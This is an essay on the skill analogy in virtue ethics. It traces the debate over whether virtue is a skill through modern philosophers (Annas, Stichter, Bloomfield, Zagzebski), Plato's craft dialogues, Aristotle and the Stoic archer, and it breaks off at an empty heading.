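# Virtue as a Skill: The Skill Analogy in Virtue Ethics

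## What it means to say that virtue is a skill

The skill analogy is the claim that virtue resembles practical skill both in how people learn it and in the kind of reasoning it takes. On this view, people get good at being honest the same way they get good at playing an instrument or treating the sick, by doing it, badly at first. Some philosophers go further and defend the skill thesis, the claim that virtues are skills whose field is moral life. Plato and the Stoics took both ideas seriously, while Aristotle compared virtues to skills but denied that they are skills. Since the 1990s, Julia Annas and other philosophers have revived the debate within virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that begins from good character rather than from duties or outcomes.

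Learning to be honest can resemble learning to play the piano. Suppose a woman takes up the piano at thirty, and a man of the same age resolves to stop telling convenient lies. Both begin with rules. She uses a set finger for each key, counts aloud and keeps her wrists level, and he tries never to say anything false. These rules soon prove inadequate. A fingering that suits one passage doesn't work in the next. The man's rule gives him little help when a dying aunt asks whether the family has forgiven her, and when he sells his flat he can follow it perfectly while letting the buyer believe in a rival offer that does not exist. Matt Stichter, in *Virtues as Skills in Virtue Epistemology*, points to the large literature on whether a negotiator may mislead the other side as a sign that it is hard to know what honesty requires, apart from the difficulty of wanting to be honest. So both learners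 go on by trying, making mistakes and hearing about them from a teacher or a hurt friend. After some years she no longer thinks about her fingers, and he seldom has to ask himself whether to tell the truth, though he still has to think about how to tell it.

The two stories differ in one way. Nobody thinks worse of her if she gives up the piano, but if he is honest only when he feels like it, he is not honest. A good part of the dispute grows out of this difference.

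### Virtue, skill and practical wisdom

A virtue is a stable good trait of character, such as honesty or courage, which shows in how a person thinks, feels and acts. In *Virtues of the Mind*, Linda Zagzebski (1996) defines virtue more strictly, as a deep and lasting acquired excellence that includes both a characteristic motive and reliable success in achieving the motive's aim. On this definition, someone who means to be kind but regularly fails does not yet have the virtue of kindness. A skill is a learned ability to do something well and reliably across varied circumstances.

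Practical wisdom, *phronêsis* in Greek, is the ability to judge well what to do, in view of a good life as a whole. It includes knowing how to achieve good ends and judging which ends are worth having, and how much. Stichter, in *The Role of Motivation and Wisdom in Virtues as Skills*, illustrates the first part with a case from Rosalind Hursthouse. A child is being swept down a river. One bystander jumps straight in and swims after the child, but cannot overcome the current. Another runs along the bank until she is well ahead, then jumps in and saves the child. Both care equally, but only the second knows how to save the child, and this knowledge looks like ordinary expertise. The second part is different. A pianist can be superb without any sound view on whether to miss her sister's wedding for a recital, since her expertise presupposes the value of playing well. Although Stichter thinks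 the virtues themselves are skills, he concludes that this second part does not fit the model of a skill. Jason Swartwood, however, has argued that practical wisdom is a skill in its own right.

Skill is easy to confuse with habit. In the everyday sense, a habit is a learned response that happens in much the same way each time, like reaching for the light switch. Gilbert Ryle, whose book *The Concept of Mind* (1949) shaped the modern discussion of know-how, contrasted habits of this kind with know-how, which can be exercised in endlessly many ways. Stichter's handbook chapter *Virtue as a Skill* uses this contrast to classify virtue as know-how. This seems right, since honesty does not consist in any one movement. The word "habit" can still cause confusion, because Aristotle's readers also call virtues habits, meaning dispositions that a person has built up through repeated action and that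 are not mindless. Virtue is also closer to habit than to skill in one respect, which is that it requires exercise. Heather Battaly observes that a person can have a skill without exercising it, but does not have a habit unless they exercise it on the right occasions.

Unlike a skill, a natural talent is not learned. Perfect pitch is a natural talent, and perhaps a placid temper is too, but a man who has never felt angry has not acquired the virtue of patience. Zagzebski also holds that a virtue takes time and work to acquire, and this is part of why people hold one another responsible for their characters.

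A skill also differs from a body of facts. A musicologist may know more about a Chopin nocturne than anyone who performs it and still be unable to play it. Bana Bashour argues that reaching the right moral judgment is neither necessary nor sufficient for behaving virtuously, and uses musical performance as the model for what else is needed. Facts still matter, however. For Zagzebski, a brave person has to be good at estimating danger, and a compassionate person has to be good at foreseeing how a particular sufferer will respond to a particular kind of comfort.

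### Three positions

Annas holds that virtue is like a skill. In *Virtue as a Skill*, Annas (1995) argued that when the ancient philosophers compared virtue to skill, they had in mind a skill's intellectual structure, the grasp of principles that lets an expert justify a particular action, rather than unreflective habit. In *Intelligent Virtue*, Annas (2011) compared learning virtue to learning farming, building and the piano. She also departed from the analogy there, arguing that people can develop skills one at a time, whereas nobody truly has one virtue without the others. Whether she thinks virtue is itself a skill is disputed. Stichter counts her among those who do, and in earlier work she called virtue a "global skill", the skill of living one's life well. *Intelligent Virtue* reads more naturally as defending a close likeness.

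Paul Bloomfield and Stichter hold that virtues are skills. In *Virtue Epistemology and the Epistemology of Virtue* (2000), Bloomfield writes that every virtue is a skill, but that some skills, such as shoemaking, are not virtues. On his view, being virtuous amounts to being an expert in living well. Stichter calls virtues specifically moral skills. He explains the similarities that Aristotle and Annas noticed between virtue and skill by saying that the two are the same sort of thing.

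Philippa Foot, James Wallace and Zagzebski hold that virtue differs in kind from skill. Foot's essay *Virtues and Vices* bases the distinction on deliberate error. Wallace's book of the same title appeals, among other things, to the value of virtue. Zagzebski makes the fullest case, partly because she gives skill a large role. She says that skills serve virtues by making a well-motivated person effective. A compassionate person needs to know what to say to the bereaved, and a generous one how to give without embarrassing anybody. But she holds that the virtue comes before the skill in a person's psychology, because "the motivational component of a virtue defines it more than external effectiveness does", whereas a skill is defined more by effectiveness than by motivation.

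She adds an argument that she had not found in earlier writers. A vice is the contrary of a virtue and not just its absence, since small children have neither. A skill, she argues, has no contrary and can only be lacking. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a pianist who has practised a bad hand position for ten years is in a different state from a beginner and will probably be harder to teach. Perhaps bad technique is not deep enough in a person to be a proper counterpart of cruelty, but then the argument depends on the depth of the trait rather than on whether it has a contrary.

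Zagzebski's definition is also in some tension with her conclusion. She says that a person may have a virtue and lack the skills that go with it, but also that virtue requires reliable success, which depends on skills. Presumably she means only that a kind person can lack some of the skills of kindness, since she grants that we would begin to doubt the fairness of a teacher who never learned to mark fairly. Stichter takes this reliance on skill as evidence for his own view. It shows at least that the two positions are closer than their labels suggest, since neither holds that a good heart is enough for virtue.

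### What the comparison is meant to explain

The oldest use of the comparison is to explain how people acquire a good character. Aristotle remarked that people become builders by building, and become just by doing just acts. If he is right, a child cannot become honest merely by being told what honesty is, in the same way that no one becomes a pianist by hearing a lecture on harmony. We should also expect people to acquire virtue gradually, so that someone can have made a good start without being fully virtuous.

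Bloomfield uses the analogy more ambitiously, to explain moral knowledge. No instrument detects wrongness, so it can seem mysterious how anybody finds out that an act is wrong. He answers that people find this out much as a doctor finds out what ails a patient. He argues that a real skill has an underlying intellectual structure, which he calls its *logos*, made up of the principles that explain why its procedures work. An expert understands those principles, has experience, and has *phronêsis*. By *phronêsis* Bloomfield means less than practical wisdom as defined above. It is a general competence used in all skills, consisting of diagnosis (working out what is going on) and problem solving (working out what to do about it). He too denies that it is itself a skill, because it has no field of its own with its own principles.

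Diagnosis means inferring an underlying fact from signs. A doctor who sees a friend panting after one flight of stairs, for example, infers that he is out of shape. Some signs are closely tied to the fact they indicate, as a tree's rings are to its age. A fever is less specific, and a doctor can infer from it only that something of a certain general type is wrong. Signs in chess are even less reliable, since an opponent who takes the bait may have fallen for the trap or may be setting one.

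Bloomfield then applies the same steps to a stock example from moral philosophy, in which someone comes upon a gang of youths burning a cat. She already holds the general principle that causing needless suffering is wrong. The cat's screams and the youths' glee are signs of needless suffering. She considers whether anything in the circumstances could make the scene other than it appears, finds nothing, and concludes that the youths are doing wrong for fun. She can then judge their characters, though cautiously, because one cruel act does not usually make a vicious person. Working out what she ought to do next is problem solving, and the answer depends partly on whether she is, say, a parent or a police officer. Emotions can also serve as signs. Unease about a stranger is rather like a fever, a real sign from which little can be inferred about its cause.

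If this is how moral judgment works, then a good person's knowledge has the same standing as a navigator's and requires no special moral sense. Bloomfield sees it as an advantage of his account that philosophers can accept it whether or not they think moral facts are independent of human conventions.

The argument assumes that moral knowledge exists, so it will not persuade someone who denies this. It is strongest on how people apply principles to cases. The principle that needless suffering is wrong was in place before the diagnosis began. In navigation, sailors revise bad principles when ships run aground. Bloomfield thinks that facts about what makes human beings flourish can correct moral principles in the same way. This may be true, but a sceptic will want to know why flourishing settles what is right.

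Good people and experts may reason alike without virtues being skills. Bloomfield says he has not proved that virtues are skills, but that he has at least found helpful analogies. The analogy may be all he needs here. If moral reasoning uses the same diagnosis and problem solving as medicine, it is no more mysterious than medicine, whether or not honesty is a skill. Annas could accept nearly all of this argument.

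The comparison with skill is also meant to explain how someone can act well without either applying moral rules in every case or making things up as she goes, since experts do neither. Bloomfield gives the example of a nutritionist who knows the general rules of good eating but breaks some of them for a patient prone to anaemia, an exception justified by her understanding of the body. He says the rule against lying similarly holds in the vast majority of cases but gives way when Nazis at the door ask where the Jews are hiding. The person who lies to them still holds to the principles behind honesty, and understands them well enough to see where the rule no longer applies. Annas and Stichter disagree about whether she must also be able to put that understanding into words.

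### The alleged differences

Not every difference between virtue and skill would count against the skill thesis. Wallace argued that virtues cannot be skills because all virtues are valuable and some skills are not. Zagzebski agrees that virtues are not skills but rejects this argument, since it shows only that some skills are not virtues. Stichter concludes more generally that virtue can be a skill even if it has features no other skill has, provided it has them because it is moral. Musical performance, similarly, is a skill even though not every skill involves music. But if virtues had turned out to be inborn, that difference would have nothing to do with morality, and the thesis would be false.

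This rule is fair but generous to defenders of the thesis, who could dismiss every difference between virtue and skill by attributing it to morality. Stichter sees this danger and warns against ad hoc rescues. To count against the thesis, then, an alleged difference must hold up when the comparison is with real experts rather than dabblers, and it must not be explained by virtue's moral subject matter.

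The debate has mostly concerned four proposed differences between skill and virtue. An expert can make a mistake on purpose and be no less an expert, as when a good speller deliberately misspells a word on the blackboard, but a person who has acted unjustly is not excused by having meant to. A person can have a skill and leave it unused, but having a virtue includes caring enough to act on it. Each skill has a limited field and a built-in goal, while virtue concerns a whole life, including which goals are worth pursuing in it. Finally, a pianist who has to force herself to play may play as skilfully as one who loves it, but on Aristotle's picture a fully virtuous person does the right thing without having to fight herself. If even one of these differences passes both tests, virtues are not skills, and the most one can claim is that they are like skills in some ways.

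## Craft and virtue in Plato and Aristotle

Most of these differences go back to Aristotle, who was responding to an older idea. In the dialogues Plato wrote in Athens in the fourth century BC, the main speaker is usually his teacher Socrates, who repeatedly compares the good person to a doctor, a ship's pilot or a horse-trainer. Each of these experts has a *technê*, a craft or expertise. The word covered much more than manual work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Episteme and Techne*, Plato's characters apply it to weaving, generalship, lyre-playing, prophecy and geometry, and Socrates mentions medicine far more often than any other craft.

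### What Socrates requires of a craft

Plato never lists the conditions for being a craft, so readers have to collect them from passages that are usually about something else. The simplest condition is that a craft has a goal, its *ergon* or characteristic work. Medicine aims at health and farming at food, and in the *Republic* Socrates distinguishes crafts by what each does.

Two more conditions come out of a quarrel about rhetoric in the *Gorgias*. Polus, a pupil of the orator Gorgias, takes rhetoric to be a craft, and Socrates says it is only a knack. He recognises four crafts of care. Medicine and physical training look after the body, judging and legislating look after the soul, and each aims at what is best for the thing in its care. Cookery only pretends to be medicine, because a cook gives people what they enjoy without asking whether it is good for them. So a craft must benefit its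 object. (Someone who knows how to heal also knows how to harm, a difficulty that Plato takes up in the *Hippias Minor*.)

Socrates' other complaint is that the cook cannot explain why anything he does works. In Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1925), he refuses "the name of art to anything that is irrational". He later returns to the contrast with the doctor, who has studied the nature of her patient and the causes of what she does, and can explain both. The cook has never studied the nature of pleasure, though pleasure is all he provides. In the *Laws*, a late dialogue, an unnamed Athenian draws a similar contrast between two sorts of doctor. One treats slaves, works from experience and explains nothing. The other treats free people and tells them what is wrong and why the treatment should help, so that they will cooperate. The first doctor laughs at the second for trying to turn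 his patients into doctors.

Socrates also expects an expert to command a whole field. In the *Ion* he questions Ion, a rhapsode (a professional reciter of poetry) who speaks splendidly about Homer but has little to say about any other poet. Socrates concludes that Ion does not speak about Homer from craft or knowledge, since a master of poetry could judge the other poets too. Annas, whose account of skill comes largely from these dialogues, accepts this conclusion but admits that it will surprise people, who would rather call Ion an expert in a small field. Stichter (2006), in *Ethical Expertise*, reports Daniel Jacobson's counterexample of a heart surgeon, who may be unfit to perform most other operations but is still considered an expert.

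The surgeon is not quite in Ion's position, because she learned general medicine first and can follow what a colleague is doing to a knee. Whether or not surgeons must understand their whole field, the demand makes good sense for virtue. If a man deals fairly with his friends and cheats strangers, we usually suspect that he is loyal but has not understood fairness, rather than crediting him with a small amount of justice that covers only friends.

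Someone who understands the principles of a field should be able to teach them, and Annas also counts teachability as a mark of genuine skill. This is a difficulty for treating virtue as a skill, because virtuous parents often raise children who lack virtue. Speakers in the *Protagoras* and the *Meno* argue on both sides of whether virtue can be taught.

### Critias and the missing product

Socrates seldom argues that virtue is a craft. He mostly assumes that the two are alike and draws conclusions from the likeness, as Tsouna (2022) observes in *Socrates and Critias Debate the Technê Analogy*. At his trial, for example, he points out that a horse-trainer improves horses while most people make them worse, and reasons that he may likewise be the one person who does the Athenians good while most others corrupt them. He also uses the likeness to examine people who claim to know what a virtue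 is.

In Plato's *Charmides*, the aristocrat Critias defines temperance (*sôphrosynê*, a mixture of self-control and good sense) as knowing oneself. Socrates reasons that if temperance is knowing something, it must be a science of something, and Critias answers that it is a science of oneself. Socrates then points out that medicine, the science of health, is useful because it produces health, which is a fine thing. Building likewise produces houses, and the other crafts have their own products. Critias should therefore be able to name the fine thing that temperance produces.

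Socrates has asked Critias a question about temperance that a builder could answer about building, but he has not yet refuted him. If Critias has no answer, then either temperance is not a science of that sort or he does not know what temperance is.

In Plato's *Charmides* (trans. Lamb, 1927), Critias rejects the question of what temperance produces. He asks Socrates to show him a product of arithmetic or geometry, as a house is the product of building or a coat of weaving. Socrates admits that he can't, but he points out that these sciences still have subjects distinct from themselves. Arithmetic is about the odd and the even, and weighing is about the heavy and the light. He asks Critias what temperance is about, other than itself.

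Most scholars read this exchange as a defeat for the craft comparison. Tsouna thinks Critias's first objection does little to weaken the comparison, because Socrates needs only that every craft be about something distinct from itself and benefit us through that thing, not that every craft produce an object such as a coat. She adds that Critias could have given the obvious reply that temperance is about the self as medicine is about health. Instead, he says that temperance is unlike every other science because it alone is the science of itself and of the other sciences.

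Socrates finds it very strange to define temperance as a science of itself and of other sciences. He asks whether there could be a kind of sight that sees no colours, only itself and other sights, or a fear that is afraid of other fears and of nothing dreadful. Critias says no each time. Even if such a science were possible, Socrates does not see what use it would be. Much later in the conversation, he says he still sees no good effect that temperance, defined this way, could have on us.

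The problem extends beyond Critias's odd definition. Suppose honesty has a product that we can describe without mentioning honesty, such as trust between business partners. Then honesty looks like a tool for getting trust, and a good enough liar might get it more easily. If honesty has no such product, it is hard to say what the honest person knows how to bring about, and so why that knowledge is worth having. Arithmetic avoids this difficulty only because other crafts use its results.

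### The craft that would make us happy

In the *Euthydemus*, Socrates and a boy called Cleinias agree that they should acquire knowledge, and ask which knowledge would make them happy. Knowing where gold is buried would not, since gold does not benefit people who don't know how to use it. Even knowing how to make people immortal would be worthless to anyone who didn't know how to use immortality. They conclude that they need a craft that includes both making something and knowing how to use it.

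This rules out several candidates. Lyre-makers hand their lyres over to players, and some speech-writers cannot deliver their own speeches. Socrates finds generalship more promising, but Cleinias replies that generals are hunters of men, and hunters pass their catch to the cook. Generals likewise hand captured cities over to politicians because they do not know how to use them.

That leaves the craft of the politicians, which Socrates calls the kingly art. All the other crafts surrender their products to it, and it alone knows how to use them. Medicine produces health and farming produces food, so the kingly art must also produce something good, and the two of them have already agreed that nothing is good except some kind of knowledge. Wealth, freedom and civil peace are in themselves neither good nor bad, so the kingly art has to make the citizens wise, not just rich and peaceful. It does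 not teach shoemaking or carpentry, and the only knowledge left for it to pass on is itself. Its product is then people who can make others good, who can make others good in turn, and nobody can say what any of them is good at. Socrates compares the search to children running after larks, and says that they thought they had reached the end of a labyrinth but found themselves back near the beginning.

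If a college qualified its graduates only to teach there, we might admire its teaching and still wonder what the college was for.

The regress depends on two assumptions. The first is that only knowledge is good. If Socrates gave that up, he could say that the kingly art produces peace and freedom, and it would become an ordinary craft, though a very important one. His reason for keeping it is that people can misuse peace and freedom. The second assumption is that the art must have a result beyond its own exercise. Without it, someone could answer that the good of knowing how to live lies in living that way. Nobody in the conversation tries this answer, but it is close to Aristotle's.

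### Did Plato give up the craft model?

Scholars have often treated these two failures as evidence about Plato's development. On the traditional account, which Tsouna questions, Plato at first shared Socrates' belief that virtue is a kind of expert knowledge. He later came to think that people also act from motives that do not come from reason. That meant virtue would need training and habit as well as knowledge, so he abandoned the comparison with craft.

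Terence Irwin defended a strong version of this story in *Plato's Moral Theory* (1977). His Socrates holds a "technical conception" of virtue, on which happiness is a definite end that we can describe in advance, like a shoe, and virtue supplies the means to it, as shoemaking does for shoes. Socrates therefore values virtue only for what it brings, a view Irwin thinks Plato later rejected. *The Technical Conception of Virtue* (1981) replied that Irwin has little or no evidence for attributing this conception to Socrates. The Socrates of the *Apology* would rather die many times over than commit an injustice, and he believes that virtue is enough for happiness.

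The second point is weaker than it looks, since a means can be enough to secure its end and still be a means. The first is harder for Irwin to explain. His argument is also weak where it infers from "virtue is like a craft" that "virtue is a means to a separate result". The inference holds for shoemaking, but in the *Charmides* Socrates concedes that it does not hold for geometry, and he keeps using the comparison afterwards.

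David Roochnik denies that Plato ever accepted the craft model of virtue. In *Of Art and Wisdom*, he argues against Irwin and Martha Nussbaum that Plato considered technical knowledge good but limited, and in need of supplementing by "nontechnical" wisdom. In *arcadian wisdom*, an interview with 3:AM Magazine, he described *technê* as knowledge of a definite field, which an expert can master and on which everyone else should defer to the expert. Moral knowledge might not be a craft in this sense, because how to live, unlike shoemaking, is probably not a definite field. On this view, Plato wrote the failures in the *Charmides* and the *Euthydemus* deliberately, to show that virtue is not a craft.

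Tsouna's own position lies between these two. She points out that in Plato's Socratic dialogues only Critias seriously challenges the comparison, and that when Socrates backs down he may be doing so for the sake of argument. In the first book of the *Republic*, Socrates returns to much the same position. Thrasymachus thinks that rulers rule for their own advantage, and Socrates replies that every craft serves the thing it is set over. Doctors seek the good of their patients, captains the good of their sailors, and rulers the good of the people they rule.

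Plato kept using the comparison in other dialogues. In the *Statesman*, a visitor from Elea likens political knowledge to weaving. In the *Laws*, the Athenian uses the example of two doctors to explain why a lawgiver should give citizens the reasons for the laws. Rachel Barney goes further than Tsouna in *Technê As a Model for Virtue in Plato* (2021), counting Plato among those who agreed that virtue is a craft or very like one. She thinks craft gave him a small, familiar example of practical reasoning in general, including its disinterested concern for an end.

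Plato seems to have used craft as a standard for moral knowledge, one that none of the people Socrates questions in these two dialogues meets. The evidence does not support the claim that he dropped the craft analogy altogether, but what the craftsman has to know does change. In the *Republic*, the philosophers who rule work like painters looking to a model, but their model is the forms of justice and goodness, which are eternal and cannot be perceived with the senses.

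### Aristotle on builders and just people

Aristotle makes his remark about builders in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he says the same of people who learn the lyre. Applying it to justice raises a puzzle, which he takes up three chapters later. I have to do just things to become just, but it seems that I could do them only if I were already just.

Aristotle argues that people can do just things before they are just, as a child can spell a word correctly by luck or with someone's help before she knows how to spell. Sarah Broadie has noted that he could have stopped there, because the example already shows that a correct result is not enough to prove a skill. But he adds that virtue is unlike craft in any case. The products of a craft have their goodness in themselves, so it is enough if they turn out a certain way. A just act also depends on the state of the person who does it. She must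 know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a fixed disposition of character.

A man may repay a loan with the right sum only because he miscounted while trying to keep some back, because the lender is about to sue him, or because he is in a passing generous mood. The lender gets his money in each case, but the man has not acted as a just person acts. When we buy a table, however, we do not usually ask what the carpenter had in mind.

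Aristotle says that only the first condition, knowledge, applies to crafts. This is hard to accept about the third, a fixed disposition. Anyone might make one good table by luck, but we call someone a carpenter because she can do it again, in different wood. Perhaps Aristotle means that her ability need not be part of her character, which is true. But if a fixed disposition only meant a reliable one, skill would need it as much as virtue does. Broadie thinks that Aristotle exaggerates in this passage. The exaggeration matters because it means that the contrast between virtue and craft depends mostly on the second condition, which gives the clearest difference: a virtuous person chooses the act for itself and a craftsman need not.

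### Making and acting

In Book VI Aristotle draws a different distinction, between craft and practical wisdom. Both deal with things that could be otherwise, such as whether there is a house on a plot, rather than things nobody deliberates about, such as the angles of a triangle. But craft is a disposition to make things, guided by true reasoning, while practical wisdom is a disposition to act and concerns living well in general. Making has an end apart from itself, as building has the house, whereas the end of acting is to act well.

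This lets Aristotle avoid the regress in the *Euthydemus*. Socrates could not say what the highest craft produces, and Aristotle can reply that knowing how to live produces nothing separate, because it is not a craft and its end is good action itself. He can also answer Critias, who was right that temperance has no product like a house but wrong to conclude that it must be its own object.

Flute-playing is a difficult case for Aristotle's distinction between making and activity. It usually produces nothing apart from the playing itself, so by his test it is an activity. Yet Plato's characters count it among the crafts, and Aristotle puts the lyre-player next to the builder when he explains how people learn crafts. If some crafts have no separate product, the lack of one does not distinguish virtue from skill.

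Aristotle's defenders can reply that the performance is the product. A flautist who is bored and thinking about her fee may play beautifully, and the audience gets what it came for, as the buyer of a house does. This is a reasonable account of flute-playing, but it changes the meaning of "product" from something separate from the activity to the part of the activity that we can judge without asking why the person did it. The contrast between making and acting then reduces to the earlier point about choosing an act for its own sake.

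The distinction also has a problem when applied to virtue, because many good acts aim at a result beyond themselves, such as a repaid debt or a rescued child. Annas calls the distinction artificial and says it goes against Aristotle's own language elsewhere, but she also takes it to be his chief reason for denying that virtue is a skill. If she is right, his chief reason is a poor one, and the condition about choice gives him a better one.

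### Which idea of skill did Aristotle reject?

Annas presents Aristotle as a "lone voice" among the ancients in denying that virtue is a skill, so on her account anyone who wants to revive the idea should look to Socrates. Stichter replies that she mistakes one ancient theory of skill for the only one. He draws on D. S. Hutchinson's reconstruction of a fourth-century BC dispute about what practical knowledge is.

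Plato was one of the thinkers Hutchinson calls intellectualists, who thought that real skill rests on a deep understanding of its subject and the principles behind it. Some Hippocratic doctors even held that nobody could prescribe properly for a human body without knowing the whole universe. The empiricists, by contrast, thought that skill comes from experience. *On Ancient Medicine* holds that medicine had developed by trial and error, without grand theories, and would be perfected in the same way. Isocrates, a teacher of rhetoric and Plato's rival as an educator, said that people acquire a skill through natural talent, practice and some instruction. Socrates thought that instruction of this sort amounted to rules of thumb.

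Stichter argues that Aristotle belongs with Isocrates on skill. Aristotle's remark about builders stresses practice, as Isocrates did. Aristotle also says that statements about conduct can only be rough, that no set of precepts covers the particular case, and that people have to consider what suits the occasion, as they do in medicine and navigation. Stichter also cites a passage from the *Metaphysics* where the example of skill is a doctor who judges that a certain remedy helps all patients of a certain constitution when they have a burning fever. Stichter says this doctor knows no more about unifying principles than a mechanic who has picked up some general truths about Toyotas. On this reading, Aristotle rejected only Socrates' picture of skill and kept the comparison between skill and virtue.

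Stichter's reading of the first two points is persuasive, but the *Metaphysics* passage gives him less support than he thinks. Aristotle is explaining there how craft differs from experience. A person with experience knows that a remedy helped Callias, Socrates and a number of others, while a person with craft knows that it helps everyone of that type and also knows the cause, which is why she can teach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example from later in the same work, in which a doctor begins with an account of what health is. She reasons that the patient will be healthy if his body is in a uniform state, that it will be in that state if he is warm, and so on back to something she can do now. This is fairly close to what Socrates demanded of doctors in the *Gorgias*. Unlike Socrates, Aristotle expects such reasoning to hold only for the most part, since heat may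 fail to have its usual effect. He seems to stand between Hutchinson's two camps.

A more serious difficulty is that Aristotle's condition about choice has nothing to do with principles or explanations. A craftsman of the sort Isocrates had in mind, who learned his trade from talent and long practice and cannot explain much of it, still need not choose his work for its own sake to be good at it. So Aristotle's distinction between virtue and craft on this ground holds whichever ancient theory of skill is true. Annas is right that he rejects the skill thesis, but he does accept much of the skill analogy, as Stichter argues, particularly about how people learn and how they judge particular cases. Aristotle even explains his doctrine that virtue aims at a mean between too much and too little by pointing out that good craftsmen aim for the right amount in their work. According to the Bryn Mawr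 Classical Review's *Technē in Aristotle's Ethics* (2011), the word *technê* occurs 377 times in his writings, and he often mentions craft and virtue together. Barney's description of him as deeply ambivalent about the model seems fair.

Noell Birondo thinks Aristotle need not have separated craft and virtue so sharply. In *Aristotle and Expertise* he suggests that Aristotle relied on the attitudes of his audience, well-bred Athenians who cared whether a pot was good but not about the potter's reasons for making it. Slaves did much of the productive work in their economy, and Aristotle thought poorly of people who earned a living by such skills, so Birondo says it would have been easy to overlook craftsmen who worked freely and cared about the point of what they did. He believes Aristotle's own argument from function, which ties being a good doctor to doctoring well, leaves room for a fuller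 idea of expertise that includes this kind of commitment.

Birondo cautiously offers the historical part of this as a conjecture. It might explain why Aristotle found the contrast obvious, but it does not show that he was wrong, since a potter who cares only about his wages may still make excellent pots. Birondo also grants that his account leaves one difference between virtue and craft, because a doctor can give up medicine but cannot give up being human.

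## The Stoic art of living and the archer

The Stoics sided with Socrates against Aristotle and held that virtue is a craft, the *technê* of living well. Zeno of Citium, who founded their school in Athens around 300 BC, had read many Socratic dialogues. The Stoics also followed Socrates in thinking that virtue alone is enough for happiness, and they said that nothing else is good, not even health or safety. These views are hard to reconcile because people usually learn a craft for what it brings about, such as healthy patients or ships that reach port. The Stoics had to explain what a craft of living could be for if none of the things it deals with is good. They did so with the example of an archer, and scholars still disagree about what it shows.

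No complete work by Zeno or his first two successors, Cleanthes and Chrysippus, survives. Much of the evidence for their views comes from *De Finibus* (trans. H. Rackham, 1931), a dialogue about the ultimate goal of life by Cicero, a Roman statesman who was not a Stoic. In its third book, the senator Cato the Younger speaks for the Stoics.

### A craft that argument cannot shake

According to several ancient authors cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zeno defined a craft as a system of cognitions unified by practice for some goal useful in life. A cognition (*katalêpsis*) is a firm grasp of something true. Someone who has memorised a hundred facts about herbs has cognitions but not yet the craft of medicine, because he has not learned, by treating people, to use the facts together. The requirement that the goal be useful in life presumably rules out burglary, even if practice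 has unified the burglar's knowledge.

Virtue fits this definition, and Chrysippus called practical wisdom a craft concerned with the things of life. But the Stoics thought it was more than an ordinary craft. Craftsmen do not generally have knowledge in the strict Stoic sense, which is so secure that no argument can dislodge it. A clever colleague might talk a good doctor out of a correct opinion about fevers, but nobody could talk the sage, the Stoics' perfectly wise person, out of a correct view of what is good. Cato adds that virtue takes more thought and practice than the other arts and demands steadfastness and consistency over a whole life. *The Stoics on Technê and the Technai* (Tsouna, 2021) connects this distinction between ordinary crafts and the wise man's knowledge with the Stoics' debt to Plato's rationalism.

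The sage's knowledge is also broad. Zeno treated the separate virtues as practical wisdom applied to different matters. Practical wisdom is justice when it deals with what we owe other people and courage when it deals with what we must endure. On the orthodox view, the sage must understand logic and physics too, since nobody can know what to fear without knowing how nature works.

The Stoics, unlike the later Plato, denied that the soul has any part besides reason. They thought that a man's fear of illness is his mistaken belief that losing his health would be bad, and that his hesitation is a wavering between two judgements. If he really knew that only virtue is good, he would not have this fear, and nothing would stop him from acting on what he knew. This removes one alleged difference between skill and virtue. A pianist can leave her skill unused because she doesn't care to play, but whoever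 has the Stoic art of living already wants to live that way. However, this psychology is hard to believe, since plenty of people fear spiders they know to be harmless.

### Crafts that depend on luck

In some crafts, a practitioner can do everything right and still fail. Alexander of Aphrodisias, who wrote commentaries on Aristotle around AD 200, explained this by comparing medicine with carpentry. A carpenter with sound timber and proper tools can build a house by following a series of steps, each with a definite result, and if she fails, she has made a mistake. A doctor can do everything medicine allows and still lose the patient, because the outcome also depends on chance. Alexander called crafts like medicine and navigation stochastic, from the Greek word for aiming, because their practitioners can aim at a result but cannot guarantee it.

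In these crafts Alexander separated the task (*ergon*, the word Plato used for a craft's characteristic work) from the goal (*telos*). The doctor's task is to do everything possible to save the patient, while her goal is the patient's recovery, which is not entirely up to her.

The distinction is older than Alexander, as Klein (2014) shows in *Of Archery and Virtue*. Aristotle had said that the function of rhetoric is to find the available means of persuasion rather than to persuade, and that a doctor can properly treat even a patient who cannot recover. The distinction allows people to judge practitioners fairly, since neither a patient's death nor a recovery proves whether the doctor was competent. The philosopher Carneades mentioned a likeness of the god Pan that appeared by accident in the stone quarries of Chios, for which no sculptor deserved credit.

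### Cato's archer

Cato begins his account of the good life with infants. Every living creature, he says, wants from birth to preserve itself, and so it seeks health and avoids harm. As a person's reason develops, she notices an order and harmony in good conduct and comes to value it far more than the things she first wanted. He compares this to meeting someone through a friend and growing fonder of the new person than of the friend. But if she still pursues health, she may seem to have two ultimate goods.

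Cato uses the archer to show that a Stoic has only one ultimate end. Suppose a man sets out to aim a spear or an arrow straight at a mark. His ultimate end is to do everything he can to aim straight. Hitting the mark is, in Rackham's translation, "to be chosen" but not "to be desired". John Sellars, in *Stoicism and the Art of Archery*, quotes a more recent translation in which it is "to be selected but not sought". The Latin is confusing and may be corrupt, so translators differ over whether the man's purpose is to aim well or to hit the mark.

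In life, the mark is something like health or safety. The Stoics called such things preferred indifferents, meaning that it normally makes sense to pursue them, although having them does not make anyone's life better. Suppose a man's brother falls seriously ill. The man finds a good doctor, sells his horse to pay her and sits up with his brother every night, but his brother dies. On the Stoic view, the man has achieved his end completely, because his end was to do all he properly could for his brother's health. If he had stolen the money to pay the doctor, he would have failed to achieve it, even if his brother had recovered.

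This makes the good man sound rather like a good doctor, but Cato immediately says that wisdom is more like stage acting and dancing than medicine or seamanship, because the end of acting and dancing lies in performing them. A dancer who has danced faultlessly has nothing further to achieve, whereas a pilot who steers faultlessly but loses the ship in a storm has not achieved the purpose of piloting. Aristotle drew a similar contrast between making and acting, but he used it to deny that virtue is a craft. Cato's reply is in effect that some crafts have no separate product either.

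Even dancing is an imperfect comparison, because one perfect step does not contain all the other movements of the art, whereas Cato thinks that every right action contains all the virtues. A man who repays a debt as he should is being brave and moderate as well as just. Cato also says that in the other arts we call a performance artistic because of how it turns out, while a wise act is right from the moment it begins. If the music stops halfway, a dancer has given only half a dance, but if a wise woman dies on her way to pay a debt, her act was already fully right.

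### The objection from Carneades and Plutarch

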